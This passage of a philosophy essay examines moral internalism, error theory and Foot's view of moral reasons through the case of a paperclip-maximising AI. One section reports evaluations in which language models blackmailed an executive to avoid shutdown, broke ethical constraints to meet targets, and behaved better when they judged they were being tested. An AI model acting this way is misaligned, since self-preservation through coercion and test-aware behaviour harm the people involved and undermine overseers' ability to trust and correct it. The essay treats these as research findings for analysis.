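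This machine is the clearest case of an amoralist because the usual explanations for a lack of moral motivation do not apply. It is not depressed or weak-willed, and its planning works perfectly. Nobody can credit it with even a faint motive to spare the patients, since paperclips are by stipulation the only thing it cares about for its own sake. Bromwich discusses Richard Joyce's example of Eugenie, whose corruption leaves her repelled by whatever she calls good. Many philosophers doubt that anyone could want evil as such, but the machine avoids this difficulty because it has no aversion to goodness.

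But a stipulated case cannot show that amoralists are possible. An internalist will accept the rest of the story but deny that the machine *judges* its act wrong, and will want to redescribe its papers. On Hare's account, they express inverted-commas judgments, which report what other people call right or wrong. Similarly, someone who complains that "justice" in his town involves a lot of public beatings is reporting what the locals call justice, not calling the beatings just.

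As with the expressivists' machine, Hare's reply fits a machine that only predicts moral verdicts, even if it never makes an error. The machine's papers are harder to explain this way. Suppose one of them argues against a practice that everybody accepts, and readers gradually come to agree. Nobody called the practice wrong when the machine wrote the paper, so the machine was not reporting what others call wrong. Hare's defender can answer that it was predicting what people would say after reading a good argument. But to make that prediction, the machine may have had to compare cases and look for inconsistencies just as a sincere philosopher does, and then the only clear difference between them is that the machine doesn't care. Brink's complaint that Hare's reply fails to take the amoralist seriously therefore has more force for this machine than for a cynic who repeats conventional opinions.

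Dung attributes to Bromwich a different redescription, on which amoralists lack genuine competence with moral terms. Bromwich herself offers no diagnosis of the amoralist and argues only that applying a word correctly is not enough for understanding it. In an example she takes from the philosopher Tyler Burge, Albert can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if anyone sat on them. Bromwich argues that he doesn't understand the concept, because he denies what is essential to sofas. So an amoralist who applies "wrong" correctly may not understand it either.

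Unlike Albert, who says strange things about sofas, the machine says nothing strange about morality. It accepts every platitude, draws fine distinctions and produces counterexamples that other philosophers accept on reflection, which Burge counts as the greatest linguistic competence. Bromwich recognises that an amoralist may talk sensibly about morality and lack only the dispositions to act. Internalists then need a further theory, she says, such as expressivism or the claim that moral beliefs motivate by themselves, to explain why the lack of motivation is a sign that no moral judgment took place. So the sofa example raises the possibility that the machine doesn't understand "wrong", but gives no positive reason to think so.

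How the machine learned its moral words may also matter. Faraci and McPherson describe a person who grows up without ethical concepts, joins a society that has them and learns to follow its conversations, but is never motivated to do what he says he ought to do. His claims about what he ought to do seem less like genuine moral judgments than those of a depressed person who used to act on hers. Some internalists therefore tie moral judgment to motivation only in people who are normal, in a sense that involves a history of acting on such judgments. A maximiser that learned its moral vocabulary from text resembles the newcomer. Other internalists require only that moral language generally goes with motivation in a linguistic community. On their view, the maximiser might take the meaning of "wrong" from human speakers and make genuine moral judgments without any motivation of its own, but a planet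 of maximisers that had only ever talked to one another could not. Neither view improves the outcome for the hospital.

### Dung's defence of the orthogonality thesis

Many people expect moral insight to come with intelligence. Dung cites Peter Railton's suggestion that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethically relevant features may share a root, so that a machine could not easily lose the second without damage to the first. In a plain-language summary of his paper, Dung adds an observation of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's, that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. He allows that a superintelligence might be the best of all reasoners about what one ought to do. But the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and skill at moral reasoning is not a goal. His argument can be set out as follows:

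1. A machine whose only final goal is paperclips has a motive to do something only if it would serve that goal.
2. Replacing the goal with a moral one would normally lead to fewer paperclips.
3. So the machine normally has no motive to replace its goal, however well it can evaluate it.

Someone who wants his football team to win has a similar reason to keep that goal, because if he stopped wanting that he might join the other side.

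The first premise needs more defence than the rest. It resembles Sinhababu's claim that reasoning produces a new desire only from an old one, so those who think that moral beliefs can create desires will reject it. They need not suppose that the machine would *choose* to change its goal, since a person who reads about factory farming may begin to care about pigs without first deciding that it would be useful to care. Externalism doesn't establish the premise, because it allows moral beliefs to cause new desires in some minds. But it denies that they must do so in every mind, and the orthogonality thesis needs only this denial at this point, because it is a claim about what is possible.

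Dung considers the objection that humans often revise their final goals. He replies first that human final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This seems weak, because people care about many other things for their own sake, and hunger strikers put some of them ahead of food. His second reply is that machines may differ from humans. In reinforcement learning, programmers specify a reward and the system learns to collect more of it, so its goal, if it has one, comes from outside its own reasoning. Some systems have learned to move in circles in video games, collecting points indefinitely instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether programmers could choose rewards this freely and still produce a system skilled at a broad range of complex real-world tasks.

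Dung also answers Häggström, who combined knowable moral truths with internalism to conclude that a superintelligence must be moral. For the sake of argument, Dung accepts strong internalism, on which moral judgment motivates an agent whatever its condition. He argues that even this is a conceptual claim about what must be true for someone to count as making a moral judgment, not a hypothesis about what moral judgments cause. Strong internalism does not rule out a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge killing wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

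Jon Tresan makes the same point with a comparison that Faraci and McPherson report. A "Tuesday belief" is any belief that someone holds on a Tuesday. Necessarily, anyone who has a Tuesday belief has it on a Tuesday, but nobody needs a psychological theory to explain this, and the person still has the same belief on Wednesday, when it no longer counts as a Tuesday belief. Moral judgment might likewise be an ordinary belief that counts as a moral judgment only while some motivation accompanies it. The machine could then hold the same belief without the motivation, and the belief would not count as a moral judgment.

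Dung's argument is less effective against internalists who hold that a moral belief *produces* the motivation. For them, an unmoved machine lacks a certain belief or doesn't understand it, which sounds like a failure of intelligence. Dung says that amoralists fail to make moral judgments for reasons unrelated to their intelligence. That is clearly true if the failure consists in the missing motivation, as it does for Hare, but not if a failure of understanding explains the missing motivation. The ethics papers still raise a problem for this kind of internalist. If a machine can predict every verdict and write every argument without the special understanding, the internalist has to explain why skill at prediction and planning would require it.

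### Whether externalists turn morality into a fetish

In decent people, motivation follows moral judgment quite reliably, and externalists have to explain this without a necessary connection. Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that they cannot do so without insulting the decent people. He imagined a voter who favours a libertarian party until someone persuades her that she ought to vote for the social democrats. If she is good and strong-willed, her motivation changes along with her judgment. The argument continues:

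1. An internalist can say that the new judgment brought the new motivation with it.
2. An externalist has to appeal to a desire that she had all along, and the only one that would fit every such change is a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.
3. In that case, she wants the particular things she judges right, such as help for the poor, only as ways of doing what is right.
4. But good people care about the poor, their friends and their children for their own sake. To care only about rightness is a fetish.

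Svavarsdóttir denied the third step. A desire to be moral may lead someone to develop a concern for the poor, and she can then care about them directly. How a desire began doesn't settle whether its object is wanted only as a means. James Dreier suggested in 2000 that the underlying desire might be second-order, a desire to *have* the desires that morality requires. If the voter becomes convinced that she has neglected the poor, this desire prompts her to start caring about them, and helping them only in order to be in the right would not satisfy it.

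Faraci and McPherson dispute the second step instead. Good people have many motives that tend to agree with their moral judgments, including kindness, respect, prudence and a wish to be able to justify what they do. Together these could explain most of the correlation, and also where it breaks down. Faraci and McPherson say that vegan philosophers often meet people who seem perfectly sincere in their conviction that they ought to be vegan, but feel no motivation to change. The suffering of distant animals engages few of those people's other motives. This explanation works less well for a convert whose new judgment serves none of her existing concerns, so an externalist may still need Svavarsdóttir's or Dreier's answer in her case.

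None of this affects whether a paperclip maximiser is possible, because Smith's charge concerns the psychology of good people and the maximiser is not good. If the charge succeeded, it would restore internalism, and Dung's second argument would apply. The charge would matter to someone who wanted to build a good machine. A machine with a final goal of doing whatever is right would be a moral fetishist by Smith's standards, but it would correct its conduct whenever it corrected a mistaken moral belief. A machine that cared directly about a fixed list of things would escape the charge, but it might keep pursuing them after learning that the list was wrong.

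### Psychopaths, patients and ordinary intuitions

If amoralists exist, psychopaths are the most obvious candidates. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair compared 10 psychopaths with 10 other inmates of British secure hospitals. He described children breaking moral rules, such as by hitting someone, or conventional rules, such as by talking in class, and asked whether the act would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. The other inmates mostly said that permission would excuse the talking but not the hitting. The psychopaths tended to condemn both even with permission. Blair took this as a sign that they do not grasp what is special about moral wrongs. If he is right, internalists can deny that psychopaths make real moral judgments.

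But inmates who hope for release have a motive to condemn everything. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, gave 109 imprisoned offenders a forced-choice version of the task that made this strategy useless. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders told moral wrongs from conventional ones, although some components of the scores did. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people, and found much the same pattern of verdicts in each group. Their title, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, goes beyond the experiment, which measured verdicts but not how much anyone cared.

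Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, are better counterexamples to internalism. They grew up with normal moral concepts and lost the associated motivation only after their injury. One patient, EVR, scored above most adults on a standard scale of moral reasoning about dilemmas, while his business and personal life fell apart. Patients like him also lack the normal rise in skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, when they look at disturbing pictures. Roskies concluded that they make genuine moral judgments without the motivation. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine objected that the tests asked about hypothetical dilemmas, whereas internalism concerns judgments such as "I ought to do this now". The missing skin response is also only indirect evidence that someone has no motivation at all.

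In *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, Kauppinen (2013) proposes a compromise that fits patients of this kind. He distinguishes moral beliefs from moral intuitions. Intuitions, on his account, are emotions in which something spontaneously seems right or wrong, and they motivate by themselves. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but cannot do it because it does not *seem* right to him. Kauppinen holds that internalism is true of moral intuitions and a kind of externalism is true of moral beliefs. If so, brain damage could remove the intuitions and leave the beliefs, and a machine without emotions might have had only beliefs from the start.

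Philosophers' intuitions about such cases conflict, so experimenters have surveyed other people. Shaun Nichols (2002) described a psychopath who says that he knows it is wrong to hurt others but does not care, and nearly 85% of participants said that the man really understood that it is wrong. *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions* (Björnsson et al. 2015) reports an attempted replication with quite different results. In further surveys, people were more willing to say that an unmotivated agent *understands* that an act is wrong than that he *believes* it is. Björnsson and colleagues concluded that a majority probably have a partly internalist idea of moral belief. These results are evidence about how people use the word "believes". They would help to decide what to call the paperclip maximiser's state of mind, but they hardly bear on whether such a machine could exist.

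### Language models that call an act wrong and do it

Some language models now do something that looks similar. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had 16 models from several developers act as email assistants in simulated companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. In one run, Grok described the plan as "risky and unethical" in its written reasoning and then carried it out.

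Li and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (December 2025), tested 12 models in more ordinary situations. In each of 40 scenarios, an agent was under pressure to meet a performance target and could do so by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4% across the models, and the highest was for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the most capable models tested. When asked separately to assess the same actions, the models often classed them as unethical.

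Anthropic has since reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards do not blackmail anyone in its test. Better training could explain this, but a model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. In the original study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

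An externalist might read Grok's remark as a sincere moral judgment with no motivation behind it. But the behaviour is equally consistent with internalism, which requires only *some* motivation, and a wish to avoid shutdown could have outweighed it. People often do what they sincerely think is wrong. Hare's reading also fits, because a model trained on human writing will tend to produce the word "unethical" near descriptions of blackmail whether or not it disapproves of anything. And the written reasoning may not report what led to the action. Deciding between these readings requires knowing whether a state inside the model functions as a moral belief, and whether that state influences the model's choices even when other goals outweigh it. Neither can be determined from the rate of blackmail. The behaviour does show that a system can produce the correct moral verdict and act against it, and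 the practical worry about intelligent machines requires only that.

### Whether people expect smarter machines to be more moral

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) asked whether the public separates moral knowledge from moral motivation in this way. They ran nine preregistered studies in Britain with nearly 4,000 participants. In most of the studies, participants read about an AI called OmegaAI, and in the five main studies others read about a man called Tom. Some versions described the agent as having very high or very low intelligence, while in others a breakthrough suddenly made an unintelligent agent superhumanly intelligent. In the last three studies, the text defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

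Those three studies measured moral competence and moral motivation separately. For competence, participants judged, for example, whether the agent knows moral norms and can predict good and bad outcomes. For motivation, they judged whether it cares about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. In one study with 362 participants, the jump in intelligence raised expected competence by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale, and expected motivation by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. Another 365 people rated directly how much the breakthrough would change the agent. They expected a large increase in the AI's competence (1.25 standard deviations) and a somewhat smaller one in its motivation (0.92), with nearly identical figures for Tom. They also expected the smarter AI to be more trustworthy and more dangerous.

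People evidently expect intelligence to improve more than a machine's writing on ethics, but they do not expect it to make machines exceptionally moral. Myers and Everett report in their supplementary material that higher intelligence raised the AI's expected morality, but apparently not above that of the average person. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 286 respondents rated the likelihood that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.62 on average, below the scale's midpoint of 3. Both sets of results come from questionnaires, and Myers and Everett's participants judged brief fictional descriptions rather than systems they had used.

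Myers and Everett call the public's inference from intelligence to good behaviour a "moral illusion" and describe it as resistance to the orthogonality thesis, though they acknowledge that the thesis allows the two to be correlated. They cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, so the inference may be roughly right about present systems. But they attribute this agreement largely to deliberate safety training. If they are correct, people who credit it to intelligence will trust a capable model just as much when its developer has skipped that training.

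## Error theory, on which there are no moral facts to discover

Error theorists agree with most externalists that moral judgments are beliefs, but think these beliefs are never true, much as beliefs about who is a witch are never true. J. L. Mackie named the view in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). If the view is correct, a superintelligent machine that looked for moral truths would find none, and the intelligence-to-morality argument fails at its first step.

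### Mackie's two claims

Mackie claims that when people call killing wrong, they mean to describe something "objectively prescriptive", a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks or wants and still directs what people do. He also claims that no such facts exist.

Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, gives an example of how a whole way of talking could be mistaken like this. European explorers in the South Pacific met islanders who called certain things *tapu*, meaning roughly that they carried a pollution that contact spreads and ritual washing removes. The islanders may have agreed perfectly about which things were *tapu*, but nothing was, because nothing carries that sort of pollution. The explorers may have made the same kind of mistake by believing in phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

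A thing can exist even if people have false beliefs about it. People once thought that whales were fish, and whales still exist. Joyce therefore asks whether we would translate a foreign word as "phlogiston" if its speakers denied that burning releases what the word names. If we would refuse, the belief that burning releases phlogiston is a non-negotiable part of the concept, and its falsity means that there is no phlogiston. An error theorist about morality has to show that objective prescriptivity is a non-negotiable part of moral concepts.

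An error theorist denies that killing is wrong, but she does not think it permissible either. Townend, in a University of York thesis on Mackie's main argument, follows Charles Pigden in holding that "not wrong" does not imply "right". On this view, acts have no moral status.

Error theory also differs from the doubt that anyone can *know* moral facts, which Scarfone defends in *The Trouble About Moral Facts* (2018). Scarfone compares people who deny moral facts to atheists, and people who doubt moral knowledge to a man who cannot count the blades of grass in Central Park at noon. The man might succeed if he had different abilities. A superintelligence might likewise have abilities that let it know moral facts, so doubt about human moral knowledge protects the orthogonality thesis less well than error theory does.

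Philosophers disagree about whether Mackie was an error theorist in the modern sense. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, counts 46 places where Mackie says that there are no *objective* values and none where he says that there are no moral values. Mackie also goes on to defend a theory of right and wrong. Gilbert Harman joked that this was like proving that God does not exist and then asking whether He is wise and loving. Berker concludes that Mackie believed in moral values that depend on human desires and choices. A superintelligence could discover such values, much as it could discover a country's laws, but we would have no reason to expect the discovery to motivate it. The discussion below assumes the standard reading, on which Mackie was an error theorist.

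### Why the three-way puzzle remains

Mackie ties motivation to moral facts rather than to moral judgments. He compares objective values to Plato's Form of the Good, which would give anyone who knew it an overriding motive to pursue it. Townend, using a distinction from David Brink, classes this as hybrid internalism, the view that anyone who *recognises* a moral fact has some motivation to act on it. A person can recognise a moral fact only if it exists, so if there are no moral facts, hybrid internalism has no consequences for what actually motivates anyone.

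Smith's puzzle concerns judgments, whether or not they are true. According to an error theorist, a person's judgment that he ought to give to famine relief is a false belief, but still a belief. If making the judgment necessarily motivates him, and beliefs alone never motivate, the contradiction remains. The error theorist cannot drop cognitivism, because it is half of her theory. She has to give up either motivational internalism or the Humean theory of motivation, unless she can reconcile all three claims as Smith hoped to.

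Giving up internalism is probably easier for the error theorist. She can say that moral judgments usually motivate because strong emotions accompany them, without claiming that they must. The machine that writes excellent ethics papers could then have false moral beliefs and not be moved by them. Brink thinks the same could happen if its beliefs were true.

### The argument from queerness

Mackie's best-known argument for his second claim is that objective values would be "of a very strange sort, utterly different from anything else in the universe". Strangeness alone proves little, since physicists have often discovered strange things. Townend reads the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in two parts. The first is that moral thought and feeling can be explained without moral facts, for instance by natural selection favouring people who cared for their kin and returned favours.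 The second is that moral facts would have some feature found nowhere else, so anyone who accepts them must also accept that the world contains a fundamentally new kind of property. Similarly, someone who hears noises at night should prefer mice to ghosts as an explanation, because mice are enough to explain the noises and ghosts would conflict with much of physics.

Jonas Olson distinguishes four features that might make moral facts queer, and he thinks only one of them supports a good argument. Evers sets out the four features in a review of Olson's *Moral Error Theory* (2014).

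The argument from supervenience starts from the claim that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If utilitarians are right, for example, being right and maximising happiness are distinct properties that necessarily go together. This conflicts with Hume's Dictum, the principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. The same principle helps to generate Smith's puzzle. But the dictum is disputed. Being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular triangle, for instance, also seem to be distinct properties that necessarily go together. Olson thinks error theorists should not rely on such a disputed principle, while Townend thinks a version of the argument succeeds.

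Mackie thought that people could detect objective values only with a special faculty, unlike any of the ways they know other things. Olson takes the worry to be about knowledge that is gained by reasoning but goes beyond definitions. Mathematics and much of philosophy appear to be knowledge of this kind, so moral knowledge would not be unusual.

A fact that nobody could know without being moved would be very odd, since anyone can know a fact of chemistry and be indifferent to it. But this oddness supports error theory only if the concept of a moral fact includes the power to motivate, and the case of the amoralist, who makes moral judgments without being moved by them, suggests that it does not.

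*Irreducible normativity.* Rain favours taking an umbrella because you want to stay dry. Other facts favour an act because it complies with a rule or belongs to someone's role. Olson argues that moral facts entail a further relation, in which a fact favours an act and the favouring does not consist in serving any desire, rule or role. He finds this relation queer, and this is the argument he defends.

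Olson also concedes that a moral realist could reasonably find nothing queer about such a relation. He tries to settle the disagreement by appealing to explanations of moral thought that don't invoke the relation. Evers objects that the argument then depends entirely on those explanations, and queerness adds nothing to it. The objection seems right, but it mainly concerns what the argument should be called. Error theorists would still have a good case if their explanation of moral thought were complete.

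### Joyce and reasons that bind whatever one wants

In a chapter called *Error theory and reasons*, Joyce doubts that motivation is at the heart of Mackie's complaint. He looks instead at the apparent inescapability of moral demands. His argument, applied to killing, runs roughly as follows:

1. If it is wrong for an agent to kill, the agent has a reason not to kill, whatever it wants.
2. All reasons for action depend on the agent's interests and desires.
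3. So no agent has a reason of the kind that line 1 requires.
4. So it is not wrong for any agent to kill.

According to a review of *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce treats line 1 as a non-negotiable part of moral talk and spends three chapters defending a version of line 2. The paperclip maximiser is a useful test of both. People who say it would be wrong for the machine to melt down a hospital do not add "provided that it cares about the patients". Joyce would say that they assume the machine has a reason to spare the hospital, when it has none because sparing the hospital serves nothing it wants.

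In *The Error in the Error Theory* (2008), Finlay agrees that nothing has this absolute authority but denies that moral judgments presuppose it. He holds that moral claims are relative to standards or ends. Philippa Foot had also rejected the first premise, arguing that moral reasons depend on the agent's ends. Olson objects that people argue about morality even with opponents who seem to share none of their basic values, as if one side had to be mistaken. Finlay replies that we rarely meet such opponents, so people who argue can usually assume enough common ground.

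The paperclip maximiser really would share no values with us, so it is a cleaner test than public debate. Most people would probably still call its conduct wrong. This favours Joyce a little, but Finlay can say that these people are judging the machine by a human standard without supposing that the standard gives it a reason to comply.

### Reasons for belief as companions in guilt

A common reply to the queerness argument is that it proves too much. Someone who has seen good evidence that the earth is very old seems to have a reason to believe it, and that reason appears to be as independent of her desires as any moral reason. If irreducible reasons are too strange to exist, then nobody has a reason to believe anything, including error theory. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument because it defends moral reasons by pointing to other things we accept that share the supposedly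 objectionable feature.

Olson answers that "reason for belief" is ambiguous. Evidence is a fact that reliably indicates another fact, as smoke indicates fire, and this relation is not normative. A person has an ordinary reason to follow the evidence if she wants true beliefs or her job requires them. Olson is prepared to accept the unwelcome consequence that someone with no such aim or role has no reason to follow the evidence, however good it is. Scarfone instead defends constitutivism about the norms of belief, the view that these norms come from the nature of believing and do not need independent normative facts.

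Olson's account fits the paperclip maximiser well. The machine follows evidence because accurate predictions lead to more paperclips, and it needs no further reason. The account also helps answer a companions-in-guilt argument against the orthogonality thesis, which says that a mind good enough to respond to reasons for belief must respond to moral reasons too. Everything Bostrom counts as intelligence requires sensitivity to which facts indicate which others, and a machine could have that sensitivity perfectly whether or not irreducible reasons for belief exist. Even if they do, it would not follow that moral reasons exist as well.

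### How far error theory protects the orthogonality thesis

Mackie accepts that whoever knew an objective value would have an overriding motive to act on it. In effect, he grants that the last two steps of the intelligence-to-morality argument would hold if there were moral facts, and he protects the orthogonality thesis only by denying that there are any. If he was right about what moral facts would be like but wrong to think that none exist, a paperclip maximiser that came to know them would stop making paperclips. Brink's externalism is safer for the thesis, because it allows the machine to know every moral fact and carry on making paperclips. Joyce's version of error theory is less exposed to this problem than Mackie's, since a reason might count in favour of sparing the hospital without motivating the machine at all.

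Mackie's doubts about moral knowledge also give the orthogonality thesis some support. If detecting values requires a special faculty, a machine could presumably be good at prediction and planning without it. And if the best explanation of human morality includes no moral facts, a machine that is very good at finding explanations might become an error theorist.

David Enoch objects that we commit ourselves to normative facts whenever we seriously ask what we should do, whether or not those facts explain anything. Townend replies that deliberating also seems to commit us to free will without settling whether we have it. The paperclip maximiser may not need to commit itself to normative facts. As Arbital points out, it can choose a policy by asking only how many paperclips each one would produce, which is a plain question of fact.

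### From paperclip maximisers to nihilism

Some people argue in the opposite direction, from the possibility of a paperclip maximiser to the conclusion that there are no moral truths:

1. A moral truth would have to move every mind that understood it.
2. A highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could understand any supposed moral truth and remain unmoved.
3. So there are no moral truths.

Line 1 is universalist moral internalism, and the rest of the argument depends on it. Arbital lists several other responses to the conflict between this premise and the paperclip maximiser. One could give up the premise or look for a hidden flaw in the reasoning about the machine. One could also refuse to call the machine intelligent even if it builds structures around stars, or deny that it truly understands morality even if it predicts everything people say about it. Withholding these words doesn't change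 what the machine can do. Finally, one could hold that such a mind must be damaged in a way that would make it less capable, which implies that a paperclip maximiser would perform worse at some task.

Arbital adds that the nihilist's argument undermines itself. The nihilist demands that a moral truth compel everyone, but the demand itself does not compel the paperclip maximiser. This is a good reply to someone who presents the demand as a norm that every mind must accept. It is less effective against an error theorist, who would present the demand as a claim about what moral words mean, because such a claim can be true without motivating anyone.

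Joyce's translation test seems a better way to assess whether universal motivating force is a non-negotiable part of the concept of wrongness. Suppose the speakers of a foreign language used a word just as we use "wrong", but thought that some minds could understand that an act was wrong and not care. We would surely still translate their word as "wrong". Externalists already think such indifference is possible with the English word. Universal motivating force therefore does not look non-negotiable.

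The second line is also open to question. The orthogonality thesis implies that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but not that it would understand morality. A moral realist who accepts the first line will reply that the machine has missed the moral facts, and the example alone cannot rule this out.

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacks the broader idea that a sound argument must persuade every mind. He starts from the fact that a mind is a physical system. If a transistor in any mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument, one could build a nearly identical mind with a mechanism that switches the output to −3 volts. "Compulsion is not a property of arguments", he writes, but of the minds that process them. Yudkowsky is discussing assent and the nihilist's premise concerns motivation, but one could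 also put such a mechanism between a belief and an action. The example does not establish the orthogonality thesis, because a mind with such a mechanism might not be very intelligent.

A later forum post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, complains that people cite the essay as a refutation of moral realism, although its point also applies to mathematics and science. Yudkowsky imagines someone drawing four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. On one standard set of starting assumptions, the chance that the next ball is red is 5/7. A mind with different assumptions can reach 2/7 by the same rules of probability. There is still a fact about what is in the barrel, so a claim can be true even if it would not persuade every possible mind.

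A nihilist could weaken the premise to require only that a truth compel every *competent* mind. Minds that reject arithmetic or ignore evidence soon fail at their aims, whereas the paperclip maximiser loses nothing by ignoring morality. The weaker premise therefore counts against moral truths but not arithmetical ones. But it is hard to see why truth should depend on usefulness. A mind could be wrong about how many hairs a dead pharaoh had without failing at anything, and there would still be a right answer. The nihilist needs a special reason to impose the requirement on moral truths, and the example of the paperclip maximiser does not provide one. If it rewrites its own code and keeps its goal, as Arbital says, observers learn which code leads to more paperclips but nothing about what is right.

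### A benevolent machine that stops believing in morality

If error theory is true, a well-meaning superintelligence might discover this. The effect on its conduct would depend on what its benevolence consists in.

Suppose a machine wants people to flourish for their own sake. On the Humean theory, this desire does not depend on any moral belief, so the machine could lose all its moral beliefs and go on helping people. Hare had argued that a world with objective values would not differ from one without them, since people would care about the same things in both. Mackie replied that only the world with objective values contains something that "backs up and validates" some of that concern. The machine would go on caring about people without that validation.

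A machine whose final goal was to do whatever is right would be in a worse position, like a machine built to collect phlogiston, which does not exist. Rules that use moral words would also fail. "Never do anything wrong" would forbid nothing, because nothing is wrong, while "Do only what is morally permissible" would forbid everything, because on Pigden's account nothing is permissible either. A small doubt about error theory might still give the machine a basis for choosing. Suppose it is 99% confident in error theory. If error theory is true, no act serves its goal better than any other, so its choices depend entirely on the remaining 1%, and it acts much as a convinced moral realist would.

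If the Humean theory is false, there could also be a machine whose moral beliefs motivate it by themselves. If it lost those beliefs, it would also lose the motives they produced. The Humean theory usually counts against the hope that intelligence will make machines good, but here it is reassuring, because it implies that no discovery about ethics could by itself remove a machine's concern for people.

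Philosophers disagree about what people should do if they accept error theory. Abolitionists want to stop making moral judgments, as people stopped accusing one another of witchcraft. Fictionalists would let morality guide their lives as a useful fiction, without believing it, an option Joyce explores in *The Myth of Morality*. Olson rejects both views. He thinks it is unclear whether moral talk does more harm than good, and he expects fictionalists to find it tiring to keep resisting the tendency to believe what they say. He recommends holding moral beliefs in everyday life and doubting them in the seminar room, partly because moral beliefs help people resist temptation. *Business as Usual?*, a chapter on error theory and internalism, argues that Mackie's advice to carry on with moral practice is incoherent, because that practice depends on a widespread belief in necessary rational connections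 between moral judgment and motivation, a belief Mackie recommends giving up.

Much of this debate concerns human weaknesses. A machine with a stable desire for people's welfare may have no temptations to resist, so it could abandon moral belief without behaving any worse. It would presumably still use moral words with people if that was better for them, but a paperclip maximiser that needed people's cooperation might use the same words.

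## Philippa Foot's view that moral reasons depend on the agent's ends

Joyce's argument for error theory assumes that if an act is wrong, the agent has a reason not to do it, whatever the agent wants. Philippa Foot denies this in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), where she argues that an act can really be wrong even if the person doing it has no reason to stop. She means a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of an act whether or not it moves anyone.

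### Two ways for a rule to be categorical

Kant distinguished between hypothetical imperatives, which tell someone what to do as a means to something he wants, and categorical imperatives, which present an act as necessary whatever he wants. The wants behind a hypothetical imperative can be long-term. In Foot's example, someone who wants to be a respectable philosopher should get up and work, even on a morning when the thought of being one leaves him cold. Many philosophers who reject the rest of Kant's ethics still agree with him that moral judgments are categorical.

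Foot starts from the way people use the word "should". If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train because we think he is going home, we take the advice back when we learn that he isn't. We don't take back a moral "should" when someone shows that it serves none of his interests or desires. But we use "should" in the same way for some rules that have nothing to do with morality. A club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't take this back on learning that the member is resigning the next day and cares nothing for his reputation in the club. Similarly, the etiquette rule that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to those who think it is nonsense.

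A rule can therefore be categorical in two senses. It may *apply* to people whatever they want, or it may *give them a reason* to comply whatever they want. Foot's argument depends on this difference:

1. Moral requirements apply to people whatever they want.
2. So do the rules of etiquette and of clubs.
3. But those rules do not by themselves give a reason to someone who doesn't care about them.
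4. So the fact that moral requirements apply to everyone does not show that they give everyone a reason.
5. No one has found a further feature of moral requirements that does show it.
6. So moral judgments have no better claim to be categorical imperatives than statements about etiquette.

Foot argues mainly for the fifth line. Some philosophers say that the amoral man contradicts himself by breaking a rule he has accepted. Foot replies that he agrees his conduct is immoral but has never accepted the rule as his own. She adds that he can consistently want others not to do to him what he plans to do to them. He "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational either, since irrational people defeat their own purposes and he can reject morality without doing so.

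Other philosophers say that morality is inescapable, or that we *have to* do what it requires. Foot looks for a sense of "have to" that would fit. A prisoner has to go along if strong men drag him, a person with a bad cold has to stay in bed or get worse, and a nurse has to make her rounds as long as she accepts her job. None of these is what people mean when they say that we have to do what morality requires. Foot suspects that these people are reporting a feeling produced by strict moral teaching. She compares it to feeling as if one is falling without believing that one is moving downwards, which nobody takes to show that "falling" has a special sense.

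The fifth line is the easiest to attack, because a feature that no one has found may still exist. John McDowell, for instance, replied to Foot that a virtuous person's view of a situation can give him a reason without a separate desire. But Foot has shown that the burden of proof lies with those who think that morality gives everyone a reason. Her comparison of morality with etiquette is also limited. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) points out, she never thought that morality was merely conventional. She had argued in the 1950s that facts about human good and harm limit what can count as a moral judgment, and she kept this view.

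### Motivation, reasons and Owen Wingrave

Foot's paper is mainly about whether a moral *requirement* must give a reason to the person it applies to, whereas motivational internalism concerns the link between moral *judgments* and motivation. A person can have either a reason or a motivation without the other. A man brought up to fight duels may be strongly motivated to duel someone who insults him, even if he has no reason to. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know that the bottle in front of him contains petrol has a reason not to drink from it, but no motivation to refrain.

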